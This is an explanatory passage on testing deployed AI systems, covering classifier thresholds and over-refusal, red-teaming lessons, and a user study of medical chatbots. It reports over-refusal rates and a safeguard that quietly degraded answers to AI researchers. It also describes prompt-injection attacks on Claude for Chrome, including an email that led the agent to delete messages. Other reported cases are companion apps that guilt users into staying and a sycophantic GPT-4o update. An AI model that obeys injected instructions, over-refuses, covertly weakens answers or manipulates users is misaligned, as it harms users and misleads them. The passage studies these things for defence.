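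A second, slower classifier can ease the tradeoff between missed harm and false alarms. Suppose it examines only the conversations the first one flags at the broad setting, keeps 98% of the correct flags, and clears 95% of the false ones. Together, the two would stop 93 harmful conversations with about 500 false alarms, catching more harm with fewer false alarms than the stricter setting. The team must measure the second classifier on conversations the first one has flagged, because those are the hard cases.

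### Fable 5's classifiers

Anthropic has adjusted this balance repeatedly on Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it. In August, Anthropic announced a change that cut these substitutions for biology by about 85% in its own tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The change was meant to help everyday users, such as people asking what a lab result meant. Anthropic had also added a new classifier when it redeployed Fable 5, and acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

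By November, Fable 5.2 was blocking about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic described the safeguards as equally robust. That could be true if the classifier improved, since a better classifier can reduce false alarms without missing more harm. Loosening the threshold on the same classifier would also reduce blocks, but it would let more harmful requests through. The drop in blocks therefore can't show whether the safeguards are as robust as before. Checking that requires attacking the new version and measuring how much still gets through. For Opus 5, Anthropic hired outside testers to do this, and one firm completed a single forbidden task in about 100 hours.

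Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 records that, given the model's abilities, the company chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" while it worked on reducing false alarms.

A team can also change which tasks the system allows. With Opus 5, Anthropic started allowing searches for security flaws in source code, the form of a program that its own developers work on. It still blocked searches for flaws in finished programs, the kind of search attackers more often need.

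### Over-refusal and partial answers

With its instructions, Opus 5 had an over-refusal rate of 0.47%, which would still mean 4,700 needless refusals per million sensitive but harmless requests. Anthropic wrote the test prompts itself. It ran the tests without the extra classifiers it uses in its products, so the rate leaves out anything those classifiers block.

For Fable 5 the difference may be large. The model refused 0.49% of harmless test requests on claude.ai. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to another model, so the share with a switch could be almost 5%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a session contains many requests and some of the switches were justified. A product team needs both, because users with harmless questions are affected whether the model refuses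 or a switch gives them a worse answer.

Instead of refusing outright, a system can usually give a partial answer, which provides the safe part of what the user wanted and withholds the rest. If someone asks the medicines chatbot how many tablets are dangerous, it can state the maximum dose on the leaflet, describe the signs of an overdose, and say who to call, without naming a lethal amount.

Anthropic's reviewers found that Opus 5 more often explained what was wrong with a borderline request and what it would not produce, while Opus 4.8 was more likely to decline flatly. They considered this an improvement, but in one case Opus 5 explained its refusal to help with fake social media posts so thoroughly that the user could have learned how platforms detect such posts. Testers should therefore grade all of a partial answer, including any reasons for holding something back.

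Substituting a weaker model, as Fable 5 does, also means the user can still get a response. Anthropic calls this a far better experience than an outright refusal. Substitution works only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability or refuses to use it, so the team has to test both models.

Users also need to know when they have received a limited answer. At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard that detected requests about developing the most advanced language models and weakened the replies without telling the user. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, describes the outcry that followed. Anthropic then made the safeguard visible and told *Wired*, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Researchers who receive a secretly weakened answer may build on it, and if the safeguard flagged their request by mistake, they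 have no reason to report it.

### Logging, repairing and retesting

A repair starts with a record that other people can use. The team adds two things to the tester's note: the failure rate over repeated trials and the reason the finding was ranked as it was. The entry should also name one person responsible for the repair and a date for the next decision. Where testers and engineers work in separate teams, as at Microsoft, the engineers would have to rediscover the failure if the entry were vague.

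One finding may need several fixes, some of which take longer than others. The health agency could block answers about children's doses today, repair the search this week, and ask its model supplier to address the problem in the next version. Anthropic did something similar with Opus 5, which gave too much detail about how abusers groom children when someone presented the request as research. The company changed the instructions on claude.ai, though the behaviour remained in the model. The log should state when the team will reconsider a temporary fix, because a block left in place after the problem is solved will keep producing false alarms.

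The retest should include wordings that the engineers have never seen. If the repaired chatbot passes all 10 recorded wordings but gives the wrong dose in 6 of 40 new ones, the engineers have fixed the examples but left most of the fault in place. After checking for over-refusal, the team runs its usual tests on other subjects, since a change to training or instructions can affect any of them. If the retest fails, the team returns the entry to its owner with the new examples and keeps some unseen wordings for the next attempt.

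Microsoft's red team recommends many rounds of testing and fixing, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles. The first of their eight lessons from more than 100 products is to know what a system can do and where people will use it. They also found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, so a team should block the simple ones first. They distinguish red teaming from standard safety tests, and say that automation helps it cover more but human judgement remains essential. They add that harms from AI systems are common but hard to measure, and that language models worsen existing security risks and add new ones.

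The paper's last lesson is that the work of securing an AI system never ends. It cites a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. The realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. Because a fix can introduce a new weakness, the paper suggests that attackers and defenders working together continuously may achieve more than a single round of testing.

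Defenders can block an attack on a whole product at several points. In one Microsoft operation, testers combined three steps to extract private user data. Blocking any one step would have stopped that attack, but attackers could still have used the remaining weaknesses in another. Practitioners drew these lessons from their own cases, and no experiment has compared break-fix cycles with other uses of the same effort.

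### Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic combined most of these fixes in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets the model read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for the user. The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page or an email and the model follows them as though they came from the user. In one test, the agent followed instructions in an email disguised as a message from an employer and deleted the user's emails.

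Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reported the first results in August 2025. Across 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a smaller set of four browser-specific attack types, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers and blocked financial, adult and pirated-content sites. The agent also asked for confirmation before actions such as purchases. The tests ran the agent without most of these confirmations, so they did not measure the default product. Willison (2025) still called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted it was wise to release such agents without completely reliable protection.

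Anthropic then trained the model on simulated pages containing hidden instructions and improved the classifiers that scan incoming content. With Opus 4.5, about 1% of attacks succeeded in a new test that gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* says that these results informed the decision to open the extension to all Max plan subscribers, but that 1% is still a meaningful risk.

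The tests for Opus 5 in July 2026 used 129 scenarios, with 10 attempts at each. They compared the model alone with a setup that scans incoming content and separately checks each action before the agent takes it.

| Model, reasoning at length | Attacks that succeeded without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

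The 2025 and 2026 figures come from different tests, so they do not form a single trend. In the 2026 test, the safeguards helped most where the model was weakest. Mythos 5 is one of Anthropic's most capable models, but without safeguards it was nearly as easy to fool as Opus 4.8, so greater capability did not make it resistant.

Despite its headline, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites OpenAI's view that the problem may never be fully solved. By the rule of three, zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios, even if those tested fairly represent the attacks users will meet. Protection also varies between products. In a coding test with 200 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded at least once in 4 of 40 scenarios against Opus 5, even with its content scanner on.

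As the measured rates fell, Anthropic relaxed some of the restrictions. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the extension was available on every paid plan. The agent could visit financial sites after asking permission, but adult and pirated-content sites remained blocked. In the newer version of the side panel, the default setting let the agent approve actions it judged low-risk. On the same page, Anthropic reports that attacks on the configuration with Opus 4.8 succeeded less than 0.08% of the time, but still advises against using the agent to manage bank accounts or handle medical information. Anthropic also holds users responsible for everything the agent does on their behalf, including purchases, even though they may be unable to see the instructions in a prompt injection.

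## Testing how people use the system

A model test of the medicines chatbot ends when the reply appears, but the parent still has to read it, find the syringe and measure the syrup. Suppose 10,000 parents ask about a dose and the chatbot gives 100 of them a wrong answer. If a fifth of those parents follow it, 20 children receive a wrong dose. If 2% of the other 9,900 parents misread or misapply a correct answer, another 198 children receive a wrong dose. The earlier formula for weekly harm includes only the chatbot's failures, so it would leave out about nine-tenths of the harm in this example.

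### Human-centred design as a procedure

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019) defines human-centred design as an approach that makes interactive systems more usable by focusing on how people use them and applying knowledge of ergonomics and usability. The standard uses "human-centred" instead of "user-centred" to include people who are affected by a system but don't use it, such as the child who swallows the syrup. ISO reviewed the standard in 2025 and kept it in force.

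In the standard, usability covers effectiveness (how accurately and completely people reach their goals), efficiency (how much time, effort and money they spend) and satisfaction. For the medicines chatbot, effectiveness means that the child gets the right dose.

The procedure has four activities, which the team repeats until the design meets its requirements.

The team studies who will use the system, what they want to do, and where and with what tools they will do it. For example, the health agency's researchers might visit families and learn that a grandmother often gives the medicine, that she reads another language, and that the syrup comes in two strengths, one twice as concentrated as the other. A red team working in an office might have missed all of this. After the visits, the testers would change whose harms they look for, and would add test questions in the grandmother's language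 and questions that don't mention the syrup's strength.

The team turns what it learned about users' needs into requirements that it can test. The agency might write, "After using the chatbot, a parent draws up the right dose from the bottle in hand or calls a pharmacist." A correct dosing table would pass a content policy but fail this requirement if parents read the wrong row.

A prototype can be as simple as a sketch, so the team can try several ideas before engineers build anything. The chatbot could ask for the strength printed on the bottle, or show a picture of a syringe filled to the right line. It could also replace free conversation with fixed questions. Researchers at Infermedica, a company that makes medical triage software, compared a questionnaire with a chat interface built on the same reasoning engine. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026) write in *Demographics, Clinical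 Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* that it is unclear how the choice of format affects what patients disclose and whether their plans match the recommended care.

The agency tests the chatbot with parents by giving them a bottle of coloured water and a syringe, asking them to use the chatbot, and measuring how much they draw up. This shows whether a correct answer leads to a safe action. ISO expects the results to change the requirements as well as the design, because many needs emerge only when people react to a proposed solution.

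The standard does not cover health or safety in detail, so the agency still needs the pharmacist's judgement and a ranking of harms to decide how many wrong doses are acceptable.

### The Oxford-led study of medical advice

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study led from Oxford that compared chatbots' own answers with what people did after using them. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants, and sampled each group to resemble the national population.

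Each participant completed up to two of ten written scenarios, imagining they were the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they based that choice on. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right action for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. A participant's answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one on the four doctors' combined list.

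The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chat window connected to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, without knowing which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home. For most people this was a search engine or a trusted website, most often that of the National Health Service (NHS). Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

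| Model | Right action, alone | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition mentioned while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high, which would mean a success rate of about 47% if a third of chatbot users succeeded. No chatbot group differed significantly from the control group in how often it chose the right action. About 43% of all responses on the choice of action were right, compared with the 20% that guessing would give, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

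Knowledge was lost at two points between the model and the final answer. One was when people described their symptoms to the chatbot. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Even a small omission could change the advice. Two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that participant to go to an emergency room and told the other to rest in a dark, quiet room and consider a painkiller, according to the replies printed in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

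The rest was lost after the chatbot replied. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions on participants' final lists, 38.7% were correct, so people were barely better than chance at picking the right suggestions. One participant trusted an answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

### How well cheaper tests predicted the result

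Bean and colleagues also checked whether a team could have foreseen these results without recruiting anyone. They gave the models 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used test based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for humans, but their exam scores for each scenario were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered correctly.

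They then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which was instructed to play the patient, use lay language and not invent symptoms. It consulted each of the three models ten times per scenario. The simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human results.

A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios were hardest. If it did this perfectly, people would score ten points higher on any scenario where simulated patients scored ten points higher, a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing an action and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, which means no relationship for the latter. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten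 chose a wrong one. Because one model played every patient, ten runs were closer to ten conversations with the same person than to conversations with ten different people.

These comparisons use ten scenarios per model, so the slopes are imprecise. A simulation built from real patients' messages might do better. A team that wants to rely on a simulation should first show that it predicts human results for the team's own product.

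### Decisions that would differ

A team that saw only the models' knowledge of conditions would probably have released the product. The other measurements suggest different decisions.

| Result | Decision it supports |
|---|---|
| Alone, the models name a relevant condition 94.9% of the time | Spend little more on teaching the model medical facts |
| Alone, they choose the right action 56.3% of the time | Improve advice on urgency before release, whatever the interface |
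| In conversation, they mention a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time | Make the chatbot ask about missing symptoms before it advises |
| Participants rarely pick out the right suggestion | Give one clear next step instead of a list of possibilities |
| The control group does as well or better | Compare the product with a link to the NHS website, and release it only if it does better |

The last decision is possible only because the study had a control group. Without one, a 43% success rate might have looked modestly better than guessing. Bean and colleagues concluded that none of the three models was ready for direct patient care. In a statement from the Oxford Internet Institute, an associate professor there compared testing with diverse, real users to the clinical trials required for new medicines.

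The participants weren't ill, however. Someone with a real headache might describe it better than a person working from a page of text, or might be too frightened to describe it well. The study is therefore better evidence for the decisions in the table than for any forecast of how many patients would be harmed.

### Evidence from newer models

The participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and models have improved greatly since. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but thought it unclear whether users would benefit. The tested models already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario, so better medical knowledge could improve that result only slightly. Newer models would have to help by asking better questions, explaining more clearly and judging urgency more accurately.

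Much of the newer research still tests models without users. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 written cases. The Oxford models also did well on written cases, so a high score on this test would not contradict the Oxford result. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) paired Japanese symptom descriptions with invented lay people and scored the action that a commercial model recommended. The model still recommended too little care for warning signs of serious illness, even with settings that made its answers more repeatable. This suggests that poor advice on urgency did not end with the 2024 models.

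*SymptomAI* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. It randomly assigned 13,917 people in the United States, through the Fitbit app, to five versions of a symptom-checking conversation. The hypothesis was that at least one version instructed to ask follow-up questions would be more accurate than a chat that the user steers. This directly tests one remedy for missing information. But the study judges accuracy by the chatbot's list of possible diagnoses, and the Oxford participants often reached wrong answers even after seeing a correct diagnosis.

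Doctors may be better placed to use such a list. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on 16 skin-disease questions each, for 736 paired decisions. The model made them more accurate overall, but they also relied on it when it was wrong. This result is better than the public's in the Oxford study, though it comes from trained users. None of these studies compares the decisions of members of the public using a current model with those of a control group, so it is still unknown whether newer models have closed the gap.

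### Who takes part in public red teaming

Members of the public can also help find failures. Singh and colleagues, who conducted interviews and observed three public red-teaming events, found that organisers looked for people who understand how models work, people who know a field such as medicine, and people who know what would hurt or offend a particular community. One interviewee, a physician who also works on machine learning, said that exam questions don't reflect the practice of medicine. A student from a small town in India asked a model about her town and received only a general answer.

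Varied testers matter most where people disagree about what is harmful. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't leak private data, so a few specialists can test for that. Whether a joke or portrayal is demeaning depends much more on who reads it. Some practitioners objected that organisers undervalue technical skill and recruit people with no training in testing.

Even a varied red team doesn't replace a user study, because its members don't behave like ordinary users. An expert on auditing algorithms told the researchers that he therefore wanted a second stage after release to measure how the product affects people.

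Testers often knew little about what happened to their findings. Organisations rarely told outside consultants what they had fixed. Some consultants had signed confidentiality agreements and chose not to report a safety problem to the company, because reporting it might have prevented them from discussing it publicly. At the public events, people could test only systems that companies had already built. One student who took part in a 2023 event at DEF CON, a hacker conference, worried that the companies were "just harvesting data".

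The interviews, held between July 2023 and May 2024, can't show how common these experiences were, but they do support the complaint that companies can consult people without giving them any influence. One of the organisers replied that the public doesn't want to be involved in the details of design and only wants protection. Even so, people who give their time need to know whether it achieved anything. A company can name who will decide on each finding and by when, then tell participants what changed and what didn't. It can also invite them, as ISO recommends, while the design is still a sketch and easy to change.

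### Cost, sample size and risk to participants

User studies are slower and more expensive than running prompts, but they don't have to be very expensive. Bean and colleagues collected their data in under eight weeks and paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for the 1,298 people in the results. That total excludes the time of seven doctors and the research staff, the platform's fees and three pilot studies. The bigger problem is that a product may change before the results arrive. A team can reduce this problem by running a study only when it changes something that affects users' decisions, and by keeping the scenarios and recruitment ready for the next version.

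Small studies can find common problems but usually miss rare ones. If a confusing screen misleads 3 in 10 people, a test with five participants has an 83% chance of revealing the problem at least once. If it misleads 1 in 100, the chance is about 5%. Even if all 30 parents in a study measure the right dose, the true rate of wrong doses could still be as high as 10%, by the rule of three. Comparing versions takes many more people. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 44% to 54% in the share who choose the right action, a team needs about 390 people for each version.

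Small samples may also be unrepresentative. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed patients for four weeks through diaries of how they used chatbots while seeking care, which can reveal habits that wouldn't show up in a single session. Of the 42 people who started, seven withdrew or lost contact, and the researchers excluded ten whose diaries were too brief or off the subject. Of the 25 who remained, 21 were women, and all had used chatbots for health before. Such a study can show what some patients do, but a team shouldn't use it to estimate what percentage of patients do it.

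Tests with real people can also expose them to the harm under study. Bean and colleagues used written cases so that nobody would act on bad advice about a real illness, and a university ethics committee approved the study. They recommend moving to more realistic conditions only after a system succeeds with written cases. Trust is also hard to measure if participants are warned about errors, because they will look for them. The invitations to the 46 physicians did not disclose that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. This concealment is easier to justify when no patient depends on the answers, an ethics committee has agreed, and the researchers correct the false information afterwards. If the study were skipped, the first people to encounter the fault would be users who had never agreed to take part in a test.

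People don't always prefer the system that helps them most. In the Oxford study, participants who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although they were no better at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions. OpenAI had the same problem in 2025 with a GPT-4o update that users had liked in trials. The update flattered users, and OpenAI withdrew it. ISO counts satisfaction as part of usability, so a team should report satisfaction and effectiveness separately, because a combined result could hide a loss in one behind a gain in the other.

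### Choosing a test

A team has to choose between a model test, a simulated user and a user study for each decision, and may need all three.

1. **Write down the decision and the outcome it depends on.** For the health agency, the decision is whether to release the dosing feature, and the outcome is the amount of syrup in the syringe.

2. **Ask whether a person's behaviour can change that outcome.** If the harm is complete once the system responds, as when it reveals another user's medicine list, a model test can measure it. If someone has to notice, understand, choose or measure something, the team will need a user study before it can claim that the product is safe.

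3. **Run the model test first in either case.** If the chatbot gives the wrong dose when it has all the facts, the engineers should repair it before anyone spends participants' time on it. Then remove some of the facts and test again. *CARE-Bench* (2026) does this with 500 medical cases, varying how much the patient has told the model so far. Its makers built the cases from existing medical dialogues because privacy rules, licences and ethics reviews make real patient conversations hard to release.

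4. **Use simulated users to look for failures in long conversations.** They are cheap enough to run after every change. A failure deserves investigation, and a real transcript can confirm it. A pass says little about people unless the team has compared the simulation with human results, scenario by scenario.

5. **Start the user study small.** Five to ten people from each important group, including those the product might serve badly, will reveal the most common misunderstandings. Fix those and test again with new people.

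6. **Run a larger study when the harm is serious or the choice between designs is close.** Assign people at random, include a group that uses what is available today, and calculate the number of participants from the smallest difference that would change the decision.

7. **If the harm is too rare or too dangerous to observe in a study, measure the mistake that precedes it.** The agency can't wait for a child to be poisoned, but it can count how many parents choose the wrong bottle strength in a written case. Repeat the study when the model, the interface or the users change enough to affect that mistake.

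## Designing warnings, confirmations and limits that people respond to

Suppose the health agency's user study shows that many parents pick the wrong bottle strength even when the chatbot's answer is correct. A change to the screen might prevent that mistake, but a better model wouldn't. The agency could warn parents about the two strengths, or ask them to confirm which one they have before the chatbot shows a dose. Interface safeguards like these prevent harm only if they change what people do, so a team has to test them on people, as it would test a classifier on messages.

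| Device | Failure it answers | Intended change | Common ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The user trusts a wrong or risky reply | The user checks before acting | People overlook it, or the product contradicts it |
| Request for confirmation | The system is about to do something harmful | The user stops it | People approve out of habit |
| Break reminder | Use goes on for so long that it crowds out sleep or company | The user stops for a while | It rarely appears, or the user carries on |
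| Age-based default with parental controls | A minor gets the adult product, or a parent doesn't know about a crisis | Protection applies without anyone choosing it, and the parent can step in | The system has the wrong age, the parent never links an account, or the teenager finds a way round |

### Warnings

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. The notice appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help users tell them apart.

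More specific warnings require a way to judge each reply. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a browser extension that uses a second model to check a chatbot's answers and displays warnings about risky ones. Participants, who already used ChatGPT or Claude, saw the warnings for about a week. The paper acknowledges that the study did not establish whether individual warnings were accurate or whether anyone behaved differently afterwards. Its trust measure also couldn't fully separate trust in the chatbot from confidence that came from having the warnings. That distinction matters because people who rely on a warning system may check unflagged answers less, so each failure it misses could do more harm.

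A product can also undermine its own warning. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, tested AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as friends or partners. The chatbots routinely claimed to be real and to have feelings, despite disclaimers to the contrary (Fortune, 2025).

Common Sense Media's later report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, compares replies to identical prompts before and after OpenAI launched the product of that name, for users aged 13 to 17, in August 2026. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The share of replies to those prompts that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Yet ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 questions about ADHD, where the psychiatrists thought none was needed. Teenagers who see many needless referrals may stop reading them,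 although the testers did not measure this. The replies also became about half as long but harder to read, going from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade American reading level. The model may have changed between the two rounds, so the comparison can't show that the teen settings caused the differences.

### Requests for confirmation

A confirmation request pauses the system before it acts so the user can refuse. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked programmers for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quoted an early Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude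 Code* (2026).

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive programmer would still approve 97% of all commands. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which suggests that they pay more attention to some requests than others. But people may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous.

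An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a special environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Either habituation or tiredness could explain the fall.

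Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a classifier to check each action, and it blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943, barely more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and the testers had no projects of their own to lose. The company also examined real sessions flagged by its safety systems and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The catch rate also doesn't account for false alarms. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions included a block, but that figure does not show how many blocks were correct.

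Frequent permission requests can lead users to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with these requests disabled. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans, with manual approval returning after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. That fallback needs its own test because it leaves the decision to a person when the agent has repeatedly attempted actions the classifier flagged as dangerous.

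Confirmations are more likely to get attention if they are rare and ask for something the user has to look up. The medicines chatbot could ask "Which strength is printed on your bottle?" instead of "Are you sure?", which a parent can answer without looking at the bottle.

### Break reminders

ChatGPT for Teens is supposed to suggest a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI reported that teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder appeared. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* gives this figure without a comparison group, and many people are about to stop after 90 minutes anyway. For example, if 480 of 1,000 long chats pause or end after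 a reminder, and 430 would have done so without one, the reminder changed the outcome in only 50.

Common Sense Media's testers saw two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders therefore appeared to depend on the length of a single chat rather than total time, and a teenager could have avoided them by starting new chats.

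Other parts of a product may encourage people to keep chatting. An audit summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that five of six companion apps used manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt, when users said goodbye. In an experiment for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), farewell messages that pressed people to respond lengthened the chat by 0.6 standard deviations compared with a control message. ChatGPT for Teens was less blatant, but when a tester said friends were worried about how much the tester talked to it, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

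### Whether long use harms people

A break reminder makes sense only if people are better off taking the break, and the evidence on this is mixed. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. It found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with others on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. However, with 183 participants, the study could have missed differences smaller than roughly 0.4 standard deviations.

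*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes another randomised study, which varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. Relationship-seeking improved people's mood temporarily but had no lasting benefit for their wellbeing. Emotional health was about the same after a month of emotional conversations as after a single session, while a month of political conversations improved it. The researchers suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took time that people could have spent on something more beneficial.

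Results look worse for longer use outside a trial. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, partly because these users had less contact with people. But people may turn to a companion because their friendships are already failing. The researchers also corrected statistically for the nearly two-thirds of users who dropped out, which helps only if their assumptions about who dropped out are right.

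The randomised studies are better evidence about cause, and they found little average harm from modest use over a few weeks. They can't rule out harm to heavy or vulnerable users, and they don't show how many minutes are too many. A 90-minute threshold is therefore a judgement that the developer should revisit.

### OpenAI's work on distress and emotional reliance

A reminder to take a break does little for someone already in crisis, and the content of the reply matters more. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to improve its replies to people in distress, according to the company's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's estimates of how many people have such conversations and how much the update helped.

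| Sign in the conversation | Users in a given week | Fall in undesired replies in real use | Fall compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Acceptable replies in automated tests, old / new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% / 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% / 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50% / 97% |

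The Decoder calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users, these shares came to 560,000 people showing signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. The groups overlap, and the estimates are sensitive to small detection errors. If the detector wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors alone would account for 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points for psychosis or mania. OpenAI acknowledged that its detection produces false positives and that the figures could change substantially.

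More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal replies, advised OpenAI on its approach and rated the models' responses. OpenAI turned its definitions of good and bad replies into detailed guides, trained the model on them and used them to track the results. The new model was meant to respond warmly to a delusion without confirming it, direct people at risk to crisis lines, and encourage users who had become attached to ChatGPT to spend time with other people.

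The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. If they had rated half the replies acceptable, chance alone would have produced 50% agreement. The remaining disagreement shows that there is no settled standard for judging some of these replies.

The improvement is probably real, since both clinicians and automated tests found one, but its size is uncertain. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other figures compare it with an earlier GPT-5. For real use, OpenAI reported only a relative fall of 65%, which could mean from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The same guides shaped the model and its grading, so both could miss a harm that the guides left out. None of the figures measures whether users were safer or sought help. In OpenAI's example of a good reply to someone who prefers AI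 to people, the model recommends human company but also says, "I can be here anytime".

City AM's article *ChatGPT* called the update "an illusion of care". Common Sense Media (2025), working with a Stanford laboratory, found the following month that ChatGPT and three competitors had improved on explicit talk of suicide but still missed other mental-health conditions in young people. OpenAI later announced evaluations that simulate extended mental-health conversations. It also added "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or violence that become clear only over time. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries did not make ordinary use worse, but it does not show whether they prevent harm.

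### Age-based defaults and parental controls

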